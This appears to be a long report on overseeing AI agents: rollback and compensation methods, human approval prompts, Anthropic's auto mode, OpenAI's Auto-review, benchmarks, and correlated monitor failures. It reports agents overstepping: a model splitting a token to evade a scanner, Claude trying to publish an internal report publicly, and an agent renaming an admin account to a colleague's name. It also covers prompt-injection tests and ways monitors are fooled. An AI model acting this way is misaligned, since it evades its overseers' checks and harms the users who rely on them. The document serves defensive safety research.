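The commentary *OpenAI shares some alignment problems* is more pessimistic, comparing a developer who keeps patching the latest problem to someone sitting on a time bomb. One way to understand the worry is to imagine a model with 100 faults and a monitor that can detect 90 of them. The developers repair each fault when an alert reveals it. Eventually the alerts stop and the model appears safe, but the ten faults that the monitor cannot detect remain.

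How serious this is depends on the repairs. Teaching a model to remember instructions addresses a cause and could prevent failures that no monitor has flagged, while blocking one particular way of splitting a token may only lead the model to use another. OpenAI's evidence that its repairs worked is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether other kinds of failure remain, because the monitor that found the first failures also shaped the tests.

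Training against a monitor is riskier still. If developers lower a model's score whenever the monitor flags its written reasoning, the model can improve its score by behaving better or by writing less revealing reasoning. In the split-token episode, the model wrote openly, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it was getting around the scanner. A monitor that relies on such openness would lose much of its value if training made the model less open. OpenAI treats monitoring agents without encouraging them to hide as a separate topic.

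*Astra is hard to monitor* argues that OpenAI plays down how much harder its Astra model has become to monitor. It quotes the model's system card, in which OpenAI says that the main defence against harm in large-scale external use is the model's underlying alignment, and that the main value of monitoring is greater visibility into misbehaviour. On that view, monitoring customers' agents mainly provides information for later repairs, and OpenAI does not expect it to catch most harmful actions in time.

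This kind of information can also help people outside the company. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced a voluntary scheme for investigating and disclosing such incidents, and the company published six reports on behaviour from the previous six months. Another developer who reads about a split token can check whether its own scanners would miss one.

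### Liability

Liability law acts after the fact by making whoever caused a harm pay for it, which gives companies a reason to take care beforehand. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell explained that liability deters too little when the harm is larger than the injurer can pay, or when the injurer may never be sued. A firm with £10 million in assets whose agent could do £1 billion of damage can lose at most £10 million, so it has little financial reason to guard against the other £990 million. An injurer may escape a lawsuit because the harm is spread thinly over many people, appears only years later or is hard to trace. If victims recover their losses in one case out of five, the firm expects to pay only a fifth of the damage it causes. Good records of what an agent did make harm easier to trace, but they don't help when a firm can't pay.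 Shavell thought that safety rules imposed in advance have the advantage under these conditions. He also thought that liability has an advantage, because companies often know more than regulators about their own risks and the cost of precautions, and he concluded that it is usually best to use both.

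## Undoing what an agent has done

Engineers can make more of an agent's damage repairable, but they have to prepare before the agent acts. The company with the billing agent could restore its price list only because Git was already storing the old versions.

Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave an early statement of this approach in *GoEX*, a design for software that carries out an agent's actions. They argued that people find it hard to check code and commands before they run, and that judging the outcome is often much easier. Tasting a cake, for example, is probably a better way to find out whether it is good than checking the recipe. They accept that this doesn't suit every task. With an audit report, it may be better to check how the work was done.

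Letting people judge an agent's actions afterwards is risky, so the design lets them undo those actions where possible. For actions that can't be undone, it uses "damage confinement", which limits the worst that can happen. A user might accept the risk of an agent sending a pizza to the wrong address, but not the risk of it reaching their bank account. In the paper's main example, an assistant sends a sensitive email to the wrong person. The software can't reverse that, so the protection is to let the assistant read emails but not send them.

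Patil and colleagues report no experiments, but later systems use many of the same techniques.

### Four ways to prepare

A snapshot is a copy of the state before the agent changes it. It can be restored even when nobody is sure what the agent did. But a snapshot protects only what it covers. A snapshot of the mirror folder would not have saved the developer's 48,218 files, because the script deleted them from somewhere else. Restoring a snapshot also removes any good changes made after it was taken. If a shop restores last night's database, it loses this morning's orders along with the agent's mistake.

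An action log with inverse operations is more selective. The software records each action and how to reverse it, so if the agent added a row to a table, the inverse deletes that row. In the GoEX design, a language model can write the inverse, and the software then tests both operations on a small copy of the database or folder. For web services, the software instead keeps a record of which reversals worked. Patil and colleagues describe this as allowing the model to be wrong at most once, but even one mistake may be unacceptable if the data are valuable. Developers who need a guarantee can supply the inverses themselves.

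Databases have long offered transactions, in which a group of changes either all take effect or all disappear. GoEX can keep a transaction open until the user accepts the result. Other users may have to wait until then, which is impractical if a job takes hours. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the saga in 1987 as an alternative. A saga splits a long transaction into short ones that take effect immediately, and pairs each with a compensating action. If a later step fails, the software runs the compensating actions for the completed steps, usually starting with the most recent because later steps may depend on earlier ones.

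Engineers can also stage an effect by preparing it without releasing it. *Cordon* (2026) describes a system that lets an agent change local files and data reversibly but queues effects on outside services. The system releases these effects only after checking the task as a whole. Staging is a blocking method, since a message cancelled in the queue never reaches anyone. Once an effect is released, Cordon treats it as unrecoverable.

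Systems can combine these techniques. According to *Janus* (2026), a system called Atomix compensates for some effects in reverse order and holds back the irreversible ones.

### A booking that fails at the last step

Suppose a travel agency's AI agent has to book a £400 flight, charge the client's card £430 and email the itinerary. The first two steps succeed, but the email fails.

Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, built a system for failures like this. It logs every tool call, and when one fails it goes through three steps:

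1. If the fault looks temporary, it tries again.
2. If that doesn't work, it asks a language model for an alternative, such as a text message to the client.
3. If that fails too, it works backwards through the log and runs the compensating action for each completed call.

In the example, the third step would refund the £430 and then cancel the flight, using the booking reference in the log. If the airline keeps a £60 cancellation fee, the agency loses that money because of an email. The first two steps are therefore much better here, and the third makes sense only if the booking is useless without the client's reply.

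*Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that the compensation is a separate operation that needs its own permissions and can itself fail. If the refund succeeds but the airline's website is down, the agency has returned the money and still owns the ticket. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) notes that undoing one agent's work may require coordination with other agents that were acting at the same time. For example, a second agent may already have booked a hotel to match the flight.

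The order of the steps matters. If the agent had sent the email first and the flight booking had then failed, the log would contain no compensating action for the email. When RAC can't find a compensating action, it treats the tool as having no side effects. It could therefore report a successful rollback while the client still believed the flight was booked. Perera and colleagues call this a simplifying assumption that may need more work. The safer default is to treat any action without a known remedy as irreversible.

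Labelling tools in advance by how reversible their actions are would help, but people disagree about the labels. Waghmare and Sufi drafted reversibility ratings for 536 tools. Their ratings differed from the tools' own labels for 118 of the 481 tools they could compare. One reviewer, working with AI assistance, matched their ratings in only 75 of 148 cases.

Perera and colleagues tested a harder booking task. An agent had to book flights for three people, but the third booking always failed, and the agent then had to cancel the first two. An ordinary agent failed all three runs. With RAC, an agent using Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in two of three runs, but one using the stronger GPT-5.4 succeeded in none. Three runs are too few to rank the models, but the results suggest that a fixed rollback procedure can still go wrong when it relies on a language model to find the compensating actions,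 as it did in these tests.

The travel agency could avoid much of this by having the agent prepare every step before completing any of them. The agent would reserve a seat, reserve the money on the card without collecting it, and draft the email. Once everything looked right, it would confirm the booking, collect the money and send the email, in that order. Releasing a reservation usually costs less than cancelling a ticket. This doesn't work for every job. If the client has to approve the itinerary before the agency buys anything, the agent must send the email first.

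### When nobody knows whether a step failed

The agent may get an error even though the email arrived, because the connection dropped before the mail service's confirmation came back. If the agent tries again, the client gets two emails. Retrying a card charge after the same kind of error would charge the client twice.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 12 simulated business tasks, including payments and database changes. Two small open models completed 83.5 per cent of runs when nothing went wrong. They recovered from a lost confirmation in only 46.7 per cent of the runs they could normally complete. Agents that simply retried caused a duplicate effect in 53 per cent of trials.

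Newer commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, did no better on the same tasks. With simple retries, they recovered in 21 per cent of the runs they could normally complete. The most effective remedy was an idempotency key, a label that lets a service recognise a repeated request and ignore it. Recovery rose to 33 per cent when the agents attached keys but only some services checked them, and to 97 per cent, with no duplicates, when every service checked them.

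Checking whether the first attempt worked before retrying also helps. The next table gives the commercial models' recovery rates on four of the tasks, grouped by when the fault occurred.

| When the fault occurred | Simple retry | Check, then retry |
|---|---|---|
| Before the service changed anything | 77% | 77% |
| Halfway through the change | 0% | 26% |
| After the change, before confirmation | 43% | 75% |

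Changes that stopped halfway were the hardest to repair. In one task, an interrupted Git operation left behind a lock file that made every later attempt fail. Knowing what had happened did not help unless there was a permitted way to fix it. Sah and colleagues used mock services and introduced only one fault per run, so recovery from several faults at once could be harder.

Idempotency keys have a further weakness when an AI agent writes the requests. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, point out that the model writes a retry afresh, so it may differ from the original. In UndoBench, the software calculated each key from the exact content of the call. With that method, if an agent slightly rewords its email when it retries, the key changes and the service sends both versions. The travel agency would do better to tie the key to the booking, so that each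 booking can produce only one itinerary email.

### Rewinding the agent as well as its files

An agent that has gone wrong usually has a misleading conversation history as well as damaged files. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves matching copies of both before each of the model's decisions. When the agent judges that it is stuck, it chooses an earlier point and writes a note about what went wrong. The software restores the files and conversation to that point and adds the note, and the agent continues.

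They tested it on 82 long engineering tasks. Each time an agent submitted its work, an automatic checker reported the first unmet requirement. A run ended in failure when the agent missed the same requirement five times in a row.

| What happened after a failed submission | Tasks completed, GPT-5.4 | Tasks completed, GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| The agent continued from where it was | 62.2% | 33.7% |
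| It started again with notes on its failures | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| It continued, with another model reviewing every action | 34.1% | 36.2% |
| It could rewind to any earlier decision | 87.8% | 51.2% |

One task shows where AgentRewind's advantage comes from. The agent had to repair a software library for astronomy files and then catalogue a collection that included six deliberately damaged test files. It ran the cataloguing program in the wrong mode, which replaced the damaged files with valid ones. When the agent continued from there, it tried to recreate the damage but couldn't match the original contents. When it restarted, it got the files back but lost its repairs to the library, and it failed after 26 attempts. With AgentRewind, it went back to just before the cataloguing, kept its repairs and chose the right mode.

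The poor result for reviewing every action shows that a weak reviewer can stop a lot of useful work. The reviewer Zhuang and colleagues used was a small model, and its unreadable answers counted as refusals. They measured completed work, not harm avoided, so the result doesn't show that undoing actions is safer than blocking them.

Zhuang and colleagues acknowledge that their system depends on an automatic checker to signal when an agent has failed. In everyday use there is often no such checker. The system also restores only the files in the agent's workspace, so it does not undo payments, emails or other effects on outside services.

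Rewinding can even make such effects worse. Wang and colleagues warn that under current rollback systems a restored agent can repeat actions it has already taken, including payments. AgentRewind partly avoids this because it doesn't rerun the steps before the restore point. But if the travel agent charges the card and then rewinds to a moment before the charge, the client has still paid and the restored conversation contains no record of the charge. Unless the agent mentioned the charge in its note, it may well charge the card again.

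### How far restoring gets

Rollback is rare in research on agents that keep information between tasks. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) classified 435 works in this area and found some rollback mechanism in 27, or about 6 per cent, while 269 dealt with retrieving stored information. The 27 include systems that only restore an agent's own memory or back out of a half-finished task. Fewer still reversed outside effects, such as a completed payment. The 435 works are a selection from the research literature and include many benchmarks, so the 6 per cent figure does not measure the share of agents in use that can undo their actions.

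Even an agent's own memory can be hard to repair. Ding and colleagues note that a stored fact that a user deletes may remain in a summary the agent wrote earlier. If the billing agent has saved a wrong address, it may use that address again even after the user deletes the entry.

Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents, mostly on research questions, and traced each failure to its origin to see how often restoring an agent's state would have been enough.

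| What restoring the agent's state would have done | Runs |
|---|---|
| It would have been enough | 35 |
| It would have replayed the fault, which lay in the plan, the task description or a rule for stopping | 56 |
| It would not have reached the fault, which had spread to shared information | 4 |

An agent that returns to a bad plan is likely to carry it out again. In the AgentRewind experiments, when Zhuang and colleagues removed the note but still restored the files and the conversation, GPT-5.4 completed only 51.2 per cent of tasks, fewer than when it continued without rewinding. Most of the benefit of rewinding therefore seems to depend on the agent knowing what to do differently.

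Detection was also weak. An agent, tool or checker flagged a deviation in 29 of the 95 runs (31 per cent). No response fully removed the error, though four removed part of it. Typically, the agents noticed that they were repeating themselves and made a new plan, but kept the false belief that had caused the problem. In 68 runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only seven of those.

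An AI model, Claude, annotated the runs behind these figures, and Wang and colleagues have no measure of how far human annotators would agree. Where people had already marked the decisive mistake, Claude placed the error's origin within one step of it in 59 per cent of runs, although the two labels don't mean quite the same thing. Nobody reran the tasks with a restore to see whether it would have worked. The sample also contained only failed runs, so the study can't show how often correction works in general. If an agent had fully corrected its error, the run would probably have succeeded and been left out.

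The biggest gap in the evidence on irreversible actions is that no agent touched a shared or outside system in 92 of the 95 runs. Nearly all of the 35 runs that a restore could have saved therefore had nothing outside to repair. Such cases are common, since few tool calls in Anthropic's data look irreversible, but they are not the cases that worry people most.

Wang and colleagues describe a separate run in which an outside effect did matter. An agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent, logged in to the company chat as an administrator, renamed its own account "Alex Turner", then sent its question to somebody else and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Restoring the agent's memory would have ended the waiting, but the account would still have had the wrong name.

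### Whether easy undo makes people careless

Making agents' actions easier to undo might lead people to take less care. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, raise this as a problem of moral hazard, in which people take more risks because somebody else bears the consequences. If rollback is readily available, developers have less reason to build good oversight and users have less reason to watch their agents. Whoever operates the rollback then bears the consequences of their mistakes.

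Suppose a company's agent makes ten mistakes a month, each costing £200, and a monthly check for £800 would prevent eight of them. The check saves £1,600, so the company pays for it. Then its cloud host starts offering free rollback. Each mistake now costs the company £20 in lost time and the host £130 in repair work. The check would save the company only £160, so the company stops paying for it. But the eight mistakes it would have prevented cost the company and the host £1,200 together, which is more than the £800 check.

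Chan and colleagues suggest offering rollback only to users who pay premiums, deductibles or a share of each repair, as in insurance. If the host charges £100 for every rollback, each mistake costs the company £120. The check then saves it £960 and is once again worth paying for. A monthly premium would have this effect only if the host raised it after repeated claims, because otherwise the company would pay the same however many mistakes its agent made. Chan and colleagues also ask whether access to rollback could depend on how reliable the agent is.

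Another reply is that taking less care is sometimes reasonable. If edits are easy to undo reliably, checking every one beforehand wastes time. The objection is strong when the person who decides how much to check doesn't suffer the consequences of mistakes, or wrongly believes that undo will work. Chan and colleagues did not measure how people behave when rollback is available.

The people who would have to reverse an action may also resist. Online merchants, for example, would find it harder to predict demand if agents' orders could be cancelled at any time. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could step in where the benefits outweigh these drawbacks, as the United States did when it gave consumers the right to dispute fraudulent card payments.

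Charging for rollback does little to prevent harm that rollback can't reverse. Someone who has stopped checking an agent's file edits because undo has always worked may stop checking its emails too. A fee for restoring files gives that person no reason to read the next email before the agent sends it, and the customer whose details are in it has no say. A company can keep undo cheap for files and still require a separate check on messages and payments.

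## Approval before an action runs

Messages and payments have to be checked before the agent sends them, and an approval gate allows this. An action can do no harm while it waits for approval, so the reviewer doesn't have to catch a mistake within a limited time. But if an email contains a customer's details, the gate protects that customer only if the reviewer recognises the problem and refuses approval.

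### What a person sees

Until August 2026, Claude Code by default showed users most commands and asked them to allow or refuse each one. Most commercial products still show little more than a raw command on one line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), which rates this among the least informative designs.

A command often doesn't reveal what it will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "make clean", which programmers use to delete files they can easily regenerate. What it deletes depends on instructions stored in the project, so the approval prompt looks the same whether the command will remove only a folder of temporary files or the source code and its entire history.

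*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, users had let actions run without a prompt, and in 31 the prompt had told them too little. A few involved both. Such reports can't show how often approval fails, because people rarely write one when a prompt has worked.

### A planted command and 1,053 testers

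The largest experiment on human approval appears in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor changed the text of one permission prompt to show a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous could run.

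Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode, its automated check. Anthropic published the totals and the two cells where the tester and auto mode disagreed, and the other two can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

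The testers stopped 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands and auto mode stopped 89 per cent. The testers' rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the obvious explanation for the fall, but differences between the testers could account for some of it, because Anthropic doesn't say whether the dangerous command came at a random point for each tester. Fatigue can't explain why testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session.

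The testers were working on code that wasn't theirs and had nothing of their own to lose, so an engineer looking after a live database might read more carefully. However, people who know they are being evaluated usually take more care. Anthropic was also studying its own product, and it had an interest in finding a large gap because it published the results in the announcement that made auto mode the default. The test may also have favoured the program, since a program trained to look for danger should recognise a clearly dangerous command. Even so, a modest bias could hardly produce 800 disagreements in one direction and six in the other. The study is good evidence that people who click through many prompts are a weak safeguard, but poor evidence about someone who approves three database changes a week.

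Anthropic also reports that Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. They may be clicking without reading, or they may be reviewing carefully and finding nearly all the commands harmless. Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presents for approval. They probably read these plans, because plans come up less often than commands and are written in ordinary language. But many may reject a plan because they want something different, so the 39 per cent doesn't measure how often they notice a danger.

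Many users turn off some or all of the prompts. By June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving rather than growing trust in the agent.

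### Better prompts

If people approve dangerous commands partly because the approval prompt contains too little information, a better prompt should help. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, using requests whose danger often lay in earlier steps. In their main example, a user asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. Several steps later, the agent asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is unremarkable, but the agent built the file from the raw invoice rows.

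In one study, 80 volunteers each received one of four kinds of prompt and decided whether to approve 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instruction and a log of every step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
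| The same facts, arranged to show their combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Arranging the same facts around the consequence seemed to help further, but with only 20 people per prompt, the evidence is weak. After adjustment, the rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower, with a 95 per cent interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. Where the danger depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with the log and 7 of 30 with the consequence prompt.

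With the plainest prompt, the volunteers still refused 45 per cent of unsafe requests, about three times the rate of Anthropic's testers. The people and tasks differed, and so did the share of requests that were unsafe. Half of the requests the volunteers saw were unsafe, so they had good reason to be suspicious. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among dozens of harmless ones, which is closer to ordinary work.

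The better prompts also take longer to answer. Someone who answers a hundred prompts a day would spend about 27 minutes with the short description and 55 minutes with the consequence prompt. That is practical for a company's few emails that carry account details, but hardly for every command a coding agent runs. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts should show whether an action is recoverable, which would help reviewers decide where to spend their time.

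### Anthropic's auto mode

Other companies and researchers have let a program decide whether to approve an action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the company's version.

1. Tools that can't change anything, such as those that read or search files, are on an allowlist and run immediately. So do actions that the user has specifically allowed, but auto mode sets aside any rule so broad that it would permit almost any command.
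2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run without a check, because people can review them through version control.
3. Everything else goes to a classifier, a model that allows or blocks each action. Its first stage gives a quick yes or no and has instructions to err towards blocking. If that stage flags the action, a second stage reasons about it more carefully and may clear it.
4. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision goes back to a person. If nobody is there to ask, the program stops.

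The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to get an action approved. It also doesn't receive the results of earlier tool calls. This keeps hostile text in web pages and files away from the classifier, but it means the classifier can't always determine where a detail came from. If the agent tries to cancel a particular job, the classifier may have no way to determine whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up.

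Auto mode blocks some mistakes and leaves others to be fixed afterwards, which is sensible as long as version control holds a copy of whatever the agent changes.

In one case inside Anthropic, a report failed to upload to an internal drive, and Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Anthropic says auto mode stopped the attempt and asked the user what to do next. A later correction could not have undone the disclosure once strangers had read the report. Anthropic chose this example, so it may not be typical.

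Auto mode became the default for new sessions on several of Anthropic's plans in August 2026. By 12 November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), though sessions without a user present still started in manual mode.

### What the error rates mean

A gate's false-negative rate is the share of dangerous actions it lets through, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions it blocks. In Anthropic's early tests, the complete check had a false-negative rate of 17 per cent and a false-positive rate of 0.4 per cent.

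Suppose the gate checks a million actions and 100 of them are dangerous. It blocks 83 of the dangerous actions and lets 17 through. It also blocks 0.4 per cent of the 999,900 harmless actions, or about 4,000. The table compares this with what would happen if every action the quick first stage flagged stayed blocked.

| | Dangerous actions that pass | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone (6.6% false negatives, 8.5% false positives) | about 7 | about 85,000 |
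| Both stages (17% and 0.4%) | 17 | about 4,000 |

Even with both stages, about one blocked action in 49 is dangerous. A person who had to review every block would mostly see false alarms and might soon start overriding blocks out of habit. Auto mode largely avoids this problem by returning the block to the agent, which usually finds another approach, so a false alarm results in one retry.

The second stage spares users about 81,000 false alarms but lets through about ten more dangerous actions. That is a good trade if the ten are deletions that somebody can reverse, but not if they are leaks of customers' records. A company could therefore choose which kinds of action go through the second stage. In the sample of tool calls that Anthropic published in February, about 0.8 per cent looked irreversible, or 8,000 in a million. If the company applied only the strict first stage to those, and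 the error rates held for them, it would have about 680 false alarms instead of 85,000.

The 17 per cent miss rate is uncertain because it comes from only 52 real actions, of which the gate missed about nine. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. The false-positive rate comes from 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic staff, whose work may not resemble that of customers.

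Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested auto mode with deliberately hostile actions, and Anthropic used the findings to strengthen the classifier. Anthropic has since reported that the share of attacks the classifier missed across those tests fell from 12 to 7 per cent. It says this is not an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary use.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among those with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This evidence comes from real work, but users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different tasks, and a model graded the harm. If dangerous attempts that auto mode blocked also led to flags, those sessions would have counted as harmless and lowered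 auto mode's percentage.

### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI released a similar approval step, Auto-review, for its coding agent Codex in April 2026. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, explain that Codex normally works in a sandbox, where it can edit certain files and run commands without asking anyone. It has to request permission to do anything outside the sandbox, such as use the network. With Auto-review, a second agent decides whether to grant the request, considering what the user wanted, the security policy and the likely effect of the action.

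OpenAI uses a separate agent to review actions because the agent doing the task is trying to finish it and may treat a restriction as an obstacle. The second agent only decides whether the action should run.

An illustration based on OpenAI's internal use starts with 10,000 actions:

- 9,280 stay inside the sandbox and need no approval.
- Of the 720 that go to Auto-review, it approves 713.
- After four of the seven refusals, Codex finds a safer way to continue.
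- After the other three, it stops and asks the user.

A person therefore has to answer three requests instead of 720. The sandbox accounts for most of this reduction, since it removes the need to judge 93 per cent of the actions. Any damage the agent does inside the sandbox has to be repaired afterwards.

Auto-review approved 99.1 per cent of a sample of real requests to leave the sandbox. OpenAI took the sample from requests that users had approved, so the figure measures how rarely Auto-review blocks requests that users would approve. It is weak evidence of safety, because if those users were like Anthropic's testers, they would have approved most dangerous requests too.

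To test safety, Trębacz and colleagues relied mainly on invented cases, because really dangerous requests are rare in OpenAI's own traffic. Auto-review refused 90.3 per cent of the cases in which an agent went beyond what its user wanted, so it would let through about 10 per cent, compared with 17 per cent for auto mode. These figures don't show which gate is better, because auto mode's figure comes from actions that agents actually attempted, and the invented cases may be easier to recognise.

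Anthropic commissioned a direct comparison from another company, Trajectory Labs, which tried to make coding agents act against their users by putting hostile text in the material the agents read. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each. None of the attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83 per cent succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. This is limited evidence about the gates themselves because, according to Anthropic, the average success rate against its latest models was only 0.09 per cent even with no gate. Auto-review made a larger difference for GPT-5.6 Sol, cutting the rate from 19.03 to 5.83 per cent. OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review by the time the results appeared.

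### Independent tests

Researchers with no stake in either product have found weaker results. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the first independent test of auto mode. It used 128 requests in which the user's aim was clear but the exact target, the scope of the action or its risk was not. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and 81.0 per cent of the dangerous ones went ahead. More than a third of the 253 never reached the classifier, mostly because they were edits inside the project, which Anthropic's second step allows on the grounds that version control covers them.

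Of the 160 actions that the classifier did check, it let through 70.3 per cent of the dangerous ones and 68.1 per cent of the harmless ones, so on these tasks it failed to distinguish between the two. Ji and colleagues don't think this contradicts Anthropic's 17 per cent, because they deliberately chose ambiguous requests. They also tested the April 2026 version of the classifier, which Anthropic has since changed. But a company whose staff often give agents vague instructions shouldn't expect the 17 per cent to apply to it.

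Wu and colleagues compared several gates, including their own, Caper. Caper runs each command in an isolated copy of the project with no network connection, records what changed and shows a summary to a model that approves or refuses. The changes stay if the model approves; otherwise, the software restores the earlier state and sends the agent the reason for the refusal.

One of their benchmarks, SABER, contains 682 ordinary programming requests that can lead to harm. The other, YoloFS-Ext, has 102 tasks in which a tool does more damage than its name suggests. Each is paired with a harmless task that looks identical from the outside.

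| Arrangement | SABER tasks that ended in harm | YoloFS-Ext tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 71.6% | – |
| Auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Agent sees its changes afterwards and may undo them | 21.2% | 35.3% | – |
| Caper | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Auto mode ran with a Chinese model, GLM-5.3-Flash, as the agent and an OpenAI model as the classifier, so these are not results for the product as Anthropic sells it. Wu and colleagues also built Caper and one of the two benchmarks. They avoided some of these problems in a further comparison that kept Claude Code and both models the same and replaced only auto mode's classifier with Caper. Harm fell from 14.8 to 10.0 per cent on SABER and from 62.7 to 6.9 per cent on YoloFS-Ext.

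Stricter judgement couldn't have achieved this. When the model in Caper read the whole conversation but no record of the effects, 17.6 per cent of the YoloFS-Ext tasks ended in harm and it blocked 61.8 per cent of their harmless twins. It blocked so many harmless tasks because it couldn't distinguish them from the harmful ones.

The third row of the table allows a rare direct comparison between repair and blocking. In that setup, the software let each command take effect and then showed the agent what had changed. The agent undid changes in 66 of the 102 YoloFS-Ext runs, and 33 of the other 36 ended in harm. On SABER, where some of the harms were leaks, this setup did no better than having no approval. Wu and colleagues point out that nobody can take back a password once the agent has sent it.

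Caper also uses rollback, but as part of approval before an action takes effect. Patil and colleagues had argued that people can judge an outcome more easily than a command, and Caper lets people see the outcome in the isolated copy first. This works only for effects that stay inside the copy, so the billing agent can't test an action that emails a customer, because the email can't be undone once it is sent.

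### Two gates

A company that doesn't trust one check can add a second and run an action only if both allow it. Suppose each check has auto mode's early error rates, and so allows 17 per cent of dangerous actions. If their errors are independent, about 2.9 per cent of dangerous actions (0.17 × 0.17) pass both.

The second check adds less if both tend to miss the same actions. For two gates that each miss a share p, the share that passes both is

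p² + ρp(1 − p)

where ρ is the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if these are independent and 1 if they always coincide. With ρ at 0.5, about ten dangerous actions pass, and with ρ at 1, all 17 do. The second gate can also double the number of harmless actions blocked, from about 4,000 to 8,000 in a million, if the two gates raise different false alarms.

The errors of the 1,053 testers were correlated with auto mode's. If the errors had been independent, about 100 of the dangerous commands would have passed both, but 110 did. The company would have needed the testers to catch the commands that auto mode allowed, but they stopped only 5.2 per cent of those, compared with 14.6 per cent of the commands it blocked. Together, the testers and auto mode would have stopped 89.6 per cent of the commands, barely more than the 89.0 per cent that auto mode would have stopped alone.

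Checks that rely on the same evidence tend to make the same errors. Zanolini (2026) studied this in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, using an agent that pays invoices. If three monitors read the same forged invoice email, all three may approve the payment. If one reads the email, another checks the company's own record of the supplier, and a third checks the supplier's web portal, the forgery misleads only the first.

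Zanolini also states exactly when a safe and useful rule for combining monitors exists. Let M be the set of all the monitors. Let A be any set of them that a single attack can lead to approve a bad payment, and R any set that a single attack can lead to reject a good one. Some rule will stop every bad payment and allow every good one if, and only if, for every possible A and R,

A ∪ R ≠ M

In words, no such pair of sets may together contain every monitor. After an attack on R, only the monitors outside R still approve a good payment, so their approval must be enough for the payment to be made. If those monitors all belong to some set A, an attacker can get the same approvals for a fraudulent payment, and it will be made too.

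If three monitors read different records and an attack can mislead only one at a time, A and R together contain at most two monitors, so the condition holds and requiring any two approvals works. If all three read the same email and a forgery misleads them all, A contains every monitor and no rule can help.

The main experiment used twelve monitors, one for each pairing of four small models with three sources. One rule allowed a payment only if monitors on at least two different sources approved it. It blocked 0.9 per cent of correct payments, while the best vote-counting rule blocked 7.4 per cent and was equally safe. But the monitors failed a worst-case test that Zanolini had specified in advance. One attack left approvals from only one source, so no rule for combining those twelve monitors could have withstood every attack in the study. The system passed the test once Zanolini added an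 ordinary program that compares the payment with the company's record and can't be persuaded.

The payments were invented, and payments are an easy case because there are independent records of the right account and amount. There is no such record of whether a customer would want a particular email sent. When a company does have independent records, a second reviewer who checks the supplier's record is more useful than a second, third or fourth opinion on the same invoice.

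### Approving steps or outcomes

Critics argue that approval usually happens at the wrong level. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) objects that people approve individual operations, while the harm comes from the outcome. A user may approve 47 individually reasonable operations without anybody asking what they lead to. The invoice file sent to the auditor is a small-scale example, and the billing agent's 3,000 small changes to the refund rules would be a large-scale one.

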